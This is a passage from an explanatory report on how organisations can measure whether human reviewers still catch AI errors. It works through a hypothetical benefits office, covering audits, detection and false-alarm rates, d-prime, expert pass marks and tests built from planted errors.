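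People may also notice an error without doing anything that a log would record. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts assessed teaching videos with the help of AI ratings, some of which contained planted errors. When asked how far they agreed with the AI, the experts marked 44% of the planted errors as wrong and only 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Anyone who counted only these revisions would have concluded that the experts could hardly tell good AI ratings from bad ones. The revisions do differ from overrides in a benefits office, because the experts were changing their own ratings and not the AI's.

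An override rate is more informative when the organisation also knows how often the AI is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, recommends comparing the two. If an independent check showed that the benefits office's AI still got 20% of non-routine cases wrong, the manager would know that reviewers who override 6% of those cases catch at most 30% of the errors. But the check needs people who can recognise errors in unusual claims, and the office may no longer employ any.

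### Why missed errors leave no record

The system records a correction when a reviewer catches an error, but if she misses one, it records the same approval it would for a correct draft. The office finds out only if something later reveals the mistake, which often doesn't happen.

Unlike a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, a benefits office sees no later event that shows what a claimant should have received. It can find out only by working through the claim again, which takes the same expertise as catching the error in the first place. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions are right, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may assume that the rules are strict, and one who gets too much has little reason to complain. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may not know how to object, or may fear that objecting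 will count against them.

Even when the harm comes to light, it can take years. An overpayment might surface at a review 18 months later, when the claimant learns they owe the office money. By then, the reviewers in the example would have missed 900 more non-routine errors than they would have with their old skill, and the person who approved the payment may have changed jobs. This month's complaints reflect how good the reviewers were the year before last.

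The third difficulty is that organisations often treat the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers when they measure an AI's accuracy. Suppose the benefits office compares the AI's drafts with the final decisions. Every error that a reviewer misses then counts as a correct draft. If the AI gets 80% of non-routine cases right throughout, it might appear to get 84% right while the reviewers are skilled and 94% right after they lose their skill. The office would mistake the loss of expertise for an improvement in its AI, and might have reviewers check fewer cases. If the supplier also trained the next version on the final decisions, the AI would learn to repeat the errors that the reviewers had missed.

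Researchers face the same difficulty. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to assess AI in public services, counts an output as correct if it matches a label chosen by human coders, and acknowledges that some labels may be wrong. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of 72 data-analysis projects by measuring what share of the human reviewers' criticisms the AI also made. A criticism that only the AI made might be a mistake or something the humans had missed, so the researchers looked separately at the major problems that no human reviewer had raised. A benefits office could similarly ask an outside expert to examine disagreements between the AI and the office's reviewers, but this would miss cases where both make the same mistake.

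### Other common measures

Throughput, the number of decisions that staff complete, tends to rise when reviewers stop finding errors. If correcting a draft takes half an hour longer than approving it, reviewers who no longer catch 50 errors a month spend 25 fewer hours on the work. A manager who rewards the fastest reviewers may therefore be rewarding those who check least. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that pressure for throughput turns case-by-case review into rubber-stamping.

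Review time is useful mainly for detecting reviews that are too short to be real checks. Nobody can check a 40-page file in 20 seconds, so a median time of 20 seconds shows that reviewers aren't doing so. But a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a file may be checking it carefully or struggling to understand it, or may have been interrupted. Averages also hide changes in how reviewers handle unusual cases. Suppose 5% of cases are non-routine, and reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of those and four minutes on each routine case. If they then spend only ten minutes on non-routine cases, the average falls only slightly, from 4.8 minutes to 4.3.

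Audits of random samples come closer to measuring whether reviewers catch errors, because somebody rechecks decisions after the reviewer has approved them. But a random sample contains few non-routine cases. If the benefits office audits 200 of its 10,000 decisions each month, about ten of them will be non-routine. A perfect auditor would find an average of 0.6 wrong decisions a month before the loss of skill and 1.6 after it. Even after the loss, she would find none in about one month in five, so a single month's result would tell the manager very little. The totals over a year would differ noticeably, at about 7 and 19, but by then the reviewers would have missed 600 more errors than they would have without the loss of skill.

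The same 200 audits would reveal far more if they all covered non-routine decisions. Each month, the auditor would expect to find 8 wrong decisions before the loss and 28 after it. But the office would have to know which cases were non-routine, and some look ordinary until somebody examines them. It would also have to include drafts that reviewers approved, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, because the errors that reviewers missed are not among the drafts they overrode.

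Auditors make mistakes, and they may not agree on what counts as an error. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a pilot in which ten annotators judged the same 50 suspected errors by a clinical AI system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether each decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Benefits law may have clearer answers than medicine, but if the auditors come from the same team as the reviewers and have lost the same skills, they may agree with each other and all be wrong.

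Training hours measure attendance, and Gan and Gan point out that counting them does not establish whether anybody became more capable. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of AI training did not protect the doctors from wrong advice. A certificate is better evidence if the holder had to pass a test, but it shows only what they could do on the day of the test, and the result depends on the cases included. If an examiner tested reviewers on 100 wrong drafts in the office's usual mix of 95 routine cases and five non-routine ones, the average score would fall only from about 90 to 87 as the reviewers lost their skill.

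Years of service don't measure recent practice, which predicted pilots' performance better than time in the job did. Someone with 20 years in the benefits office may have spent the last six approving drafts.

Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't help much either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident even while they missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Reviewers in the benefits office have little reason to become less confident as they lose skill, because a missed error feels the same as a correct approval and nobody tells them about it later.

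### An accounting firm that lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm where several of these measures failed at once. In 2008 the firm adopted a program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. These assets lose value over time, and an accountant has to record the loss, known as depreciation. In the firm's country this is hard because company accounts and tax returns follow different rules. The differences add up over the years, and a mismatch is difficult to trace once it has grown. The program calculated the depreciation, accounted for changes in the law and produced a report that looked like the official tax form.

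The program worked very well. The tax authorities had often queried the firm's reports but now rarely did, and the accountants had more time for other work. The firm sent one of them to outside courses, and that person trained the rest. One accountant had been with the firm for 15 years when the researchers interviewed her. A manager looking at errors, efficiency, training and experience would have had no reason to worry.

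Meanwhile, the accountants had stopped checking the reports before they submitted them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. One recalled that she often tuned out during internal training because the software already did what the training covered. Nobody tested their skills. Their team leader later said that "all was well as long as we had" the program.

After seven years, senior managers withdrew the program because they wanted all accounting on one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage depreciation in spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences in depreciation between the accounts and the tax returns. The accountants had not known that the program did this, or even that it needed doing. The firm had to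 call in the program's supplier to find the cause and produce correct reports.

The firm could not tell from years of good results what its accountants could do without the program. The case does not show people failing to catch a system's errors, because the program had rarely made any. But if it had started to miscalculate, accountants who submitted its reports unread would probably not have noticed, and they would not have had the sudden change of system that eventually exposed the problem in this case.

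Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on 25 interviews in which people recalled events that had taken place over years. Only four employees had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and two of them had joined the department at about the time the program arrived, so those two may never have learned the harder parts of the work. Some of the trouble may also have come from the departure of the colleague who had attended the outside courses, who left soon after the decision to withdraw the program, and from the extra work the change gave everyone else.

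Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI*, reports that the accounting manager still considered the program highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. He may be right that the program was worth having. It saved work every month for seven years, while the loss of skill caused problems once, at the end, and only because the firm changed its software.

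### Better checkers and weaker reserves

An organisation can let expertise fade without being complacent. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues, much as Bainbridge did, that a better AI system can weaken oversight. Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a careful organisation might accept this.

In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation decides how much routine work to leave to staff as practice and how much training to give them. Practice and training both cost money, but skill fades without them. The organisation foresees this loss of skill, bears the full cost of every error that gets through, and tries to keep its total costs as low as possible.

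Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in how good their checkers were. Each had gone a long time without a failure before its checker stopped working. Staff wrongly flagged 5% of correct work throughout.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
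| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation misses fewer than 1% of errors on an ordinary day. When the checker fails, the organisation misses 78.5%, close to the 87.4% that people untrained in the task would miss. Its staff then start to rebuild their skill, and after ten periods they are only about six percentage points behind the staff who had the weakest checker.

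These figures all come from a simulation. Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any real organisation. A period in the model has no set length, so "ten periods" could be weeks or years. The benefits office therefore can't use the simulation to work out how much skill its reviewers have lost, but the simulation does show how the incentive works.

Practice prevents fewer errors when the checker is good, but it costs the same. Suppose skilled staff can catch half of whatever the checker misses. If it misses 40 errors in 100, they catch 20. If it misses two, they catch one, and the organisation may reasonably decide that this is not worth the cost of practice. The skill would be valuable during a failure, but in the simulation a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so the organisation gives that benefit little weight.

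Averaged over all periods, the organisation with the best checker also misses fewer errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. A board that saw only this average would prefer the better checker, and it would be right if the aim were to miss fewer errors overall. But when the checker fails, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. Whether the higher rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the people affected during a failure.

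Organisations have a stronger incentive to let their staff lose skill when others bear the harm from errors. Gan and Gan also simulated an organisation that had the intermediate checker but bore only 30% of the harm. When its checker first failed, it detected 23% of errors instead of 50%. A benefits office is in a similar position if claimants bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

The effect depends on the checker being a partial substitute for people. Some tools are more useful when experts use them, and an organisation might invest more in its staff when such a tool improves. Training could also be cheap enough to replace the lost practice.

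The model may be too optimistic because it covers only failures that the organisation recognises, so that staff begin to rebuild their skill at once. The accounting firm knew exactly when it would lose its program, yet still took months to discover what its accountants could no longer do. In the benefits office, the AI keeps running and presents a wrong answer on an unusual claim in the same confident format as all its other answers. Staff don't notice the failure, so they don't start retraining.

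## Deciding which errors staff must catch and how reliably

An organisation can't test its reviewers until it has decided what they should be able to catch. "The AI's errors" is too vague, because a reviewer could spot every misspelt name and never notice a miscalculated income. The benefits office needs a list of specific kinds of error, with someone responsible for catching each kind and a limit on how many that person may miss.

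### Listing the errors that matter

An error belongs near the top of the list if it does serious harm and nothing else would catch it. Suppose the office's AI copies the wrong rent from a tenancy agreement 60 times a month, and a later comparison with landlords' records corrects nine in ten of these. The AI also applies the wrong country's rules to ten families a month, which no later step would reveal. Without a reviewer, six rent errors and ten family errors would remain each month. The family errors are also worse, because a family could lose its whole benefit, whereas a wrong rent may cost a tenant only a little each week.

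A later check adds little if it repeats the reviewer's mistakes. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. The check also has to come early enough to prevent harm. An annual review that finds an underpayment after 11 months does not help a tenant who was evicted in the fourth month.

The office should also record whether each kind of error occurs in routine or non-routine cases, because reviewers get far less practice with non-routine ones. Part of its list might look like this:

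| Error in the AI's drafts | Harm if missed | What else might catch it | Type of case | Who should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rent copied from an agreement | Small weekly loss or overpayment | Comparison with landlords' records | Routine | Any reviewer |
| Seasonal earnings averaged over the wrong months | Large debt or underpayment | Annual review | Non-routine | Reviewer experienced in self-employment |
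| Wrong country's rules applied to a family | Loss of the whole benefit | Nothing, unless the family appeals | Non-routine | Cross-border specialist |
| Old rule applied after a change in the law | Same mistake in many claims | Nothing at first | Non-routine until the AI is revalidated | Reviewer briefed on the change |
| Slightly more refusals for one group of claimants | Discrimination | Nothing in any single claim | Visible only across cases | Oversight specialist |

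### Finding the non-routine cases

Incident records and appeals are a good place to start, although they leave out errors that nobody noticed or complained about.

The office can find further difficult cases by giving the same unusual files to two experienced officers and comparing their decisions. If they disagree, one of them may lack knowledge the case requires, or the rule may be unclear. If the rule is unclear, the office should clarify it before counting either answer as an error.

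Rule changes are easier to anticipate. When a new rule takes effect, every claim it covers becomes non-routine, however common, because nobody has validated the AI on such claims. The office can also compare the claims it receives with those the supplier validated the system on. If the supplier tested no claims from people with income abroad, those claims belong on the list even if the AI has made no known errors in them.

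The list will still be incomplete. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their method does not protect against unknown kinds of failure. The office can reduce this problem by letting reviewers send a specialist any claim that seems odd, even if it fits nothing on the list, and by adding a new entry when similar referrals keep arriving.

### Assigning errors to roles

Gaube and colleagues add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties, to the oversight of single outputs and of the whole system. In the benefits office, a reviewer should catch the wrong averaging period in one claim, and an oversight specialist should notice if the AI makes that mistake in every claim from seasonal workers. A compliance officer could then require the supplier to fix it.

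One person or role needs to be clearly responsible for each kind of error. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system with two designated overseers, and found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. If a reviewer and a cross-border specialist both see a family's claim, each may assume that the other has checked which country should pay. The office should write down who checks what, and when the reviewer has to pass the claim on.

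An organisation can have enough reviewers overall but too few people in a particular role. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers assess papers and area chairs weigh the reviews. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reviewers more than doubled, but submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. Similarly, a benefits office could hire 20 reviewers and still have only one person who understands cross-border claims.

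### Working back from tolerable harm

An office can set a target by deciding how many errors it can accept and calculating the detection rate this requires. The AI in the benefits office makes 100 errors a month in non-routine claims. If the office decides it can accept 25 of them reaching claimants, reviewers have to catch the other 75, a detection rate of 75%.

The number 25 is a judgement about harm, and the office should be able to defend it to the people affected. The office might consider how many wrong decisions it can find and correct before they cause debt or eviction. No team of reviewers could meet a target of zero, although it would be easier to defend in public.

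An overall target can hide a serious gap. If ten of the 100 errors involve cross-border families, reviewers could miss all ten and still reach 75% by catching 75 of the other 90. The most harmful errors therefore need their own targets.

The calculation also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a rule change raised its errors from 100 to 150 a month, reviewers would have to catch 83% of them to keep missed errors at 25. If a better model cut the errors to 37.5, catching 33% would be enough, and the office could meet its target with a team that has lost most of its skill. That may be acceptable while the new model works well, but the team would be badly prepared if the model's accuracy fell again. The office may therefore want to keep a minimum detection rate even as the AI improves.

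### Measuring skill with d′

A detection rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it, but the two can be hard to weigh against each other. It isn't obvious whether a reviewer who catches 80% of errors with 10% false alarms is more skilled than one who catches 70% with 3%. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), combines the two rates into one number:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

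Here z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve's area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. Any spreadsheet program can calculate these values.

The first reviewer above has a d′ of 2.12 and the second 2.41, so the second is better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. Someone who rejects one draft in five at random has a d′ of 0, because they reject wrong and correct drafts at the same rate.

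The formula comes from signal detection theory. Applied to review, the theory assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some suspicion, weak or strong, that it is wrong. For correct drafts, the strength of this suspicion follows a bell curve. For wrong drafts, it follows a second curve of the same shape, shifted towards stronger suspicion. The distance between the two peaks is d′. The reviewer rejects a draft when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but d′ stays the same.

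*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measuring accuracy, or how often people agree with an AI, doesn't reveal whether a system's design has shifted this threshold. A benefits office that records both rates can tell whether a reviewer has become less skilled or only more reluctant to reject drafts.

In the simplified example, reviewers never rejected a correct draft, so their false-alarm rate was 0% and d′ has no finite value. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of the 400 correct non-routine drafts, or 20 a month. The target of 75% detection then requires a d′ of 0.674 − (−1.645), which is 2.32. The original team, which catches 80%, has a d′ of 2.49 and meets the target. The later team, which catches 30%, has a d′ of only 1.12.

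### Choosing a false-alarm limit and a time limit

The office can choose a false-alarm limit by comparing the harm of a missed error with that of a needless rejection. If a team with a d′ of exactly 2.32 lowers its threshold so that false alarms rise from 5% to 10%, it rejects 20 more correct drafts a month and catches about ten more errors. The change is worthwhile if a missed error is more than twice as bad as a needless rejection. Going from 10% to 20% adds another 40 needless rejections but catches only about eight more errors, or one for every five rejections.

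The same limit would make little sense for routine claims. The AI gets 9,405 of these right each month, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 470 needless rejections to catch at most 95 errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a signal-detection model of people who take advice from an AI. A tendency to accept the AI's advice improves overall accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

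Breast-screening programmes face the same choice when they limit the recall rate, the share of women they call back for further tests. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, notes that observational studies support these limits by showing a level above which extra recalls do more harm than good. But *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) says it is unclear how such targets affect the number of cancers found, especially when radiologists have to keep to a set rate. A benefits reviewer who has almost used up a monthly quota of rejections might approve a doubtful draft to stay within it. The office would do better to use the limit for judging test results than as a quota on daily work.

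The target also needs a time limit, because d′ measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong drafts from correct ones, not how long she takes. If reviewers have 20 minutes for a non-routine claim, a test that gives them an afternoon will overstate what they can catch at work. Reviewers also need to catch errors in time to act on them, for example before the office sends the payment or refusal letter. The full standard might be that reviewers catch at least 75% of the listed errors in non-routine drafts and reject at most 5% of correct ones, in an average of 20 minutes a claim and before the decision goes out.

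### Asking experts to set a pass mark

Examiners often set pass marks for professional examinations by the Angoff method. Each member of an expert panel imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The average of the estimates becomes the pass mark. For example, a panel might look at four wrong drafts and estimate that a barely competent benefits reviewer would have chances of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of catching them. The pass mark would be 75%.

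The General Medical Council (GMC), the UK's regulator of doctors, uses a modified version in an exam for doctors who qualified abroad. The GMC's *External Examiner Report* (2024) describes a panel whose members have recently worked with doctors at the level the exam requires. The session begins with a statement of that level, which is the knowledge a doctor needs to work safely in the second year after medical school with only the job's normal support. Members rate each question privately, discuss any on which they differ widely, and can then change their ratings. The GMC also makes it harder to pass by luck by adding a standard error of measurement, an allowance for chance in the scores, to the pass mark.

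Two panels can still reach very different results. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) divided 12 dental lecturers into two similar panels that rated the same exam. On the 20 multiple-choice questions, one panel's median pass mark was about 50% and the other's was 66%, even after three rounds of rating with feedback and a discussion. A student who scored 60% would have passed under only one of the panels. The lecturers were all new to the method, so experienced judges might agree more closely. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* also cautions that no method of setting a pass mark is a gold standard.

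Ho and colleagues also tried the Ebel method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and by how essential they are, then estimate a success rate for each group. With this method, the two panels' pass marks on the multiple-choice questions were closer, at about 47% and 56%. It may suit the benefits office better, because the panel can put the most harmful errors in the "essential" group and expect reviewers to catch more of them.

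The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* describes another approach, which sets the pass mark from the scores of people whom judges have already rated as just above or below minimum competence. The benefits office could use this approach only if it had another way to tell which of its reviewers were competent.

Breast radiology offers a closer model, because it sets standards for detection and false alarms together. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2015), in *Criteria for identifying radiologists with acceptable screening mammography interpretive performance*, had six experts set a standard using a method based on Angoff's. The experts first worked independently, then saw each other's answers and the results of practising radiologists, and voted again until they agreed. The final standard allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15% for radiologists who find at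 least 80% of cancers, and up to 12% for those who find 75–79%. d′ is 1.88 for a radiologist with 80% detection and 15% false alarms, and 1.85 for one with 75% and 12%, so the experts allowed a different balance of errors but required almost the same skill.

The practising radiologists' results also influenced the standard. An earlier version required radiologists to clear between 88% and 95% of women without cancer. The experts raised the upper limit to 97% after seeing that half of the radiologists who cleared more than 95% still found enough cancers. This and other changes raised the share of radiologists who met the standard from 51% to 69%. A panel needs to know what good practitioners achieve, but results from a group that has lost its skills could lead it to set the standard too low. In the benefits office, a panel whose colleagues have approved AI drafts for six years may picture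 one of those colleagues when it imagines the barely competent reviewer.

The office can work back from harm to determine how many errors it needs to catch, and use a panel to estimate how many a competent person would catch. If the panel's estimate is 60%, the office should add a second safeguard for those claims or stop using the AI for them, rather than simply lower its 75% target. If the estimate is 90%, the office could set 75% as the minimum and 90% as the goal, just as breast-screening guidelines often set "acceptable" and "desirable" levels.

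### The reserve needed when a check fails

A team that just meets its target today may fall below it before new training takes effect. Suppose the office adds a program that flags doubtful drafts, and the program stops working for several months after a rule change. Throughout those months, the office wants reviewers to catch at least 75% of non-routine errors without the program. It can start training more people immediately, but they will not be ready for some months.

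Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the team must have at the start. They measure skill in units of d′ squared, because independent sources of evidence add up in those units. Even people with no training in the task catch some errors, so the calculation subtracts their d′ squared and applies only to the skill above that level:

skill needed at the start = skill required ÷ q^(L−1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training starts to help. If training helps from the fourth period after the failure begins, the team must rely on its existing skill in the first period and the three after it. That skill shrinks three times, so the exponent is L − 1.

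For the benefits office, take a period of one month, a q of 0.9 and an L of 4. Assume that untrained people have a d′ squared of 0.25, which means they would catch about 13% of errors at 5% false alarms. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Detecting 75% of errors at 5% false alarms takes a d′ of 2.32, or 5.38 when squared.
2. Subtracting the untrained level of 0.25 leaves 5.13.
3. Dividing by 0.9³, which is 0.729, gives 7.04.
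4. Adding back the 0.25 gives 7.29, the square of a d′ of 2.70.

At 5% false alarms, a d′ of 2.70 corresponds to a detection rate of about 85%. The original team, at 80%, would meet the 75% minimum for two months and then fall below it:

| Detection at the start | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 71% | 68% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| 85% | 82% | 79% | 75% |

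Training already under way reduces the reserve the team needs. If it raised d′ squared by one unit after two months, the team could start at about 79%, and the original team would stay above the minimum throughout.

The 10% monthly loss, the four-month delay and the untrained level are all hypothetical, and real skill may not fade at a constant rate. The rule assumes that checking drafts without the program does not itself restore skill, though it might. It also uses the equal-variance model, in which the two bell curves have the same width. If wrong drafts vary more than correct ones in how suspicious they look, the same d′ will not give the same detection rate. The office would need to replace the assumed values with measurements of its own staff before relying on the 85%.

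A fixed minimum can require more skill than an organisation would choose just to keep its average costs low. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring organisations to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed added no costs for those with the two weaker checkers, because they already kept enough skill. It raised costs by about 15% for those with the best checker. With a minimum, though, the office doesn't have to estimate how often the program will fail, which is hard to know if it has failed only once.

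### Ways to lower the requirement

An office that can't build up this much skill can accept more false alarms while the program is down. Each row below gives the d′ that reviewers need to catch 75% of non-routine errors, using the same assumptions about fading skill and delayed training:

| False-alarm rate | Correct drafts rejected a month (of 400) | d′ needed for 75% detection | d′ needed at the start |
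|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.32 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 40 | 1.96 | 2.27 |
| 20% | 80 | 1.52 | 1.75 |

At a 20% false-alarm rate, the original team's d′ of 2.49 is more than enough for the whole four months. The less skilled team's 1.12 is too low even on the first day. To catch 75% of errors, that team would have to reject about a third of all correct drafts, or 131 a month. Somebody also has to decide the rejected claims properly, and if that takes the same scarce expertise, the office will face the same shortage at that step.

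In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the best checker failed, allowing 20% false alarms instead of 5% would have raised detection from 21.5% to 50.6% with no additional skill.

The office could also defer some decisions. If it held back 200 of the 500 non-routine claims each month, and these were as error-prone as the rest, the AI would make 60 errors in the remaining 300. Reviewers could miss 25 of those errors, so they would need to catch only 58%. But the held claims would pile up, and a family without income may suffer more from a three-month wait than from a small mistake in its payment. Deferral suits claims where waiting does little harm, such as a review of a payment that will continue in the meantime.

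Suspending the service entirely removes the need for reviewers to catch errors, because no decisions go out. A hospital might be able to suspend an optional screening tool, but a benefits office usually can't stop paying people. It could suspend only the AI and have staff decide non-routine claims themselves. That would prevent new AI errors, but staff would need to know benefits law at least as well as they need to when checking the AI's drafts.

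## Testing staff with planted errors and unaided cases

The benefits office now has a standard for non-routine claims. Reviewers should catch at least 75% of the listed errors and reject at most 5% of correct drafts, in an average of 20 minutes a claim. The AI makes about 100 errors a month in these claims, or about four for each of the office's 25 reviewers. Four errors are too few to judge a reviewer by, and someone would first have to find the ones that reviewers missed.

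The office can get enough errors by planting known mistakes in drafts and recording who finds them. It can also give reviewers an unaided test, in which they decide claims without seeing the AI's draft. Gan and Gan propose a measurement protocol that combines the two, though they present it as a set of assessment questions, not a validated standard.

### Choosing the cases

Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the cases they would face if the automated system failed. Those cases tend to be unfamiliar, because a system often fails when the work has changed beyond what its developers validated. A random sample of claims would contain few of them, so the office should choose most of its test cases from the non-routine part of its error list.

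The office can test staff with old claims from its files or invent new ones. Old claims have the contradictory letters and missing payslips that make real work hard, but a reviewer may remember them, and the office has to remove personal details. Invented claims can cover situations that the files don't, such as a rule that takes effect next month, but the people who write them tend to make them too tidy. A reasonable default is to use old files with new names, dates and amounts, and to invent claims only to fill the gaps.

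### Settling the right answers

At least two experts should decide each case without seeing the AI's draft or each other's answers. They should come from outside the team because the team may have lost the skills being tested. The office can also use claims that a tribunal has already decided on appeal.

When the experts still disagree after discussing a case, the office can drop it from the test or ask a third expert to decide. Dropping it makes the test fairer but also easier, since experts often disagree about the hardest cases. If a reviewer could lose her role over the result, fairness matters more, and the office can use the disputed cases for training instead.

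Mistakes in the answer key limit what the test can show. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a reviewer who gets every case right will score only 95%.

### Planting the errors

The most realistic planted errors are mistakes the AI has made before. But the office knows about those because somebody noticed them, so they may be easier than average to catch. The office can also plant whatever kind of error it needs by editing a correct draft by hand, or it could ask the supplier for something like the forced-error mode AESIA suggests.

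Planting an error by hand can leave inconsistencies that reveal it. For example, if the test author averages a fisherman's earnings over the wrong months but forgets to change the weekly payment further down, a reviewer could catch the error with a calculator and no knowledge of benefits law. The author has to carry the mistake through the whole draft, as the AI would. The office can check the drafts by showing them to someone who knows nothing about benefits. If that person can pick out the planted errors, the test is not measuring expertise.

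Each draft should contain only one planted error, and reviewers should say what is wrong when they reject a draft. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects a draft because she dislikes its wording gets credit for catching an error she missed, such as the use of the wrong country's rules.

Gan and Gan caution that planted errors measure only how well staff catch the kinds of error planted. The office can partly address this by asking an outside specialist to add a few errors of kinds not on its list, and scoring those separately.

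### Mixing in correct drafts

A test also needs correct drafts, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything. Using equal numbers of wrong and correct drafts measures fairly efficiently how often reviewers miss errors and how often they reject correct work. But such a test would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in their real work, where errors are rarer, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

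Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects, and the researchers varied how often a tool was there:

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Searching a picture takes seconds, so these rates may not carry over to someone who spends 20 minutes on a file, though the direction of the effect probably does. Later research attributes much of the effect to a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors in a test and wrongly rejects 5% of correct drafts. Her d′, which measures how well she tells wrong drafts from correct ones, is 2.49. If she becomes more reluctant to reject drafts in her daily work, and wrongly rejects only 1% of correct ones, she will catch only 56% of errors with the same d′.

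A test in which errors are as rare as they are at work would be very long. One in five of the AI's non-routine drafts is wrong, so a test with 29 errors would need 145 drafts, or about 48 hours of reviewing. Across all claims, fewer than 2% of drafts are wrong, so 29 errors would take about 1,500 drafts. It would be more practical to measure skill in a short test with many errors, then plant a few errors in ordinary work to see how often reviewers catch them there. The office shouldn't tell reviewers what share of the test drafts is wrong.

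### Testing with and without the AI

The office can compare reviewers' work with and without the AI by dividing the cases at random into two sets, A and B. Half the reviewers decide set A with the AI's drafts and set B without them, and the other half do the reverse. No reviewer sees the same case twice, and if one set is easier, that doesn't favor either condition.

The alternative is to give everyone the same cases twice, several weeks apart, as Kim and colleagues did with brain scans. This shows directly whether the AI changed a person's mind about a case. But reviewers may remember a family's complicated story more easily than a scan.

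When a reviewer works without a draft, the office compares her decision with the experts' answer. If she decides a claim correctly, she knew enough to catch the error planted in the other group's draft. If she gets a claim wrong when the other group's draft was correct, she might well have rejected that draft. The comparison is simpler where people draft the work and the AI flags possible errors, because the office can use the same drafts and hide the flags.

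Gan and Gan also recommend testing the automated system alone on the same cases. The benefits office would have its AI draft all the test claims before anyone planted errors, then count how many drafts differ from the experts' answers. If the error rate is higher than in last year's test on comparable claims, the AI may have become less reliable without anyone noticing.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

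Suppose a reviewer sees 40 planted errors and 60 correct drafts. She catches 31 of the errors (77.5%) and wrongly rejects four of the correct drafts (6.7%), which gives a d′ of 2.26. She meets the standard for detection but goes over the false-alarm limit by one draft.

The office should also score each kind of error separately, since the most harmful kinds have their own targets. It should record how long the staff member took and decide beforehand whether a late catch counts.

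### Repeating the test with new cases

A second test shows whether skill has faded if it is as hard as the first. The office can write enough cases for both tests at the start and divide them at random, though a change in the law may make some of the cases saved for the second test out of date. It can also reuse a few secret cases in each test to compare difficulty. If reviewers have discussed those cases, their scores will rise without any gain in skill.

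Testing the team twice also lets the office estimate how fast skill fades, which it needs to calculate its reserve. Suppose the team has an unaided d′ of 2.49 in January and 2.00 in July, and did almost no unaided work in between. Squaring these figures and subtracting the untrained level of 0.25 gives 5.95 and 3.75. The team therefore kept about 63% of its skill over six months, a loss of about 7% a month, which is slightly slower than the 10% assumed earlier.

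If reviewers did practise in between, this calculation mixes up fading with new learning. Gan and Gan suggest recording how much practice and training people had, then using regression, a statistical method, to estimate the separate effect of each factor. Chance variation in the test scores would make skill seem to fade faster than it does, so they correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately.

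### How many cases a test needs

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but chance plays a large part in a test this short. The 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so she could be excellent or fall short of the 75% standard.
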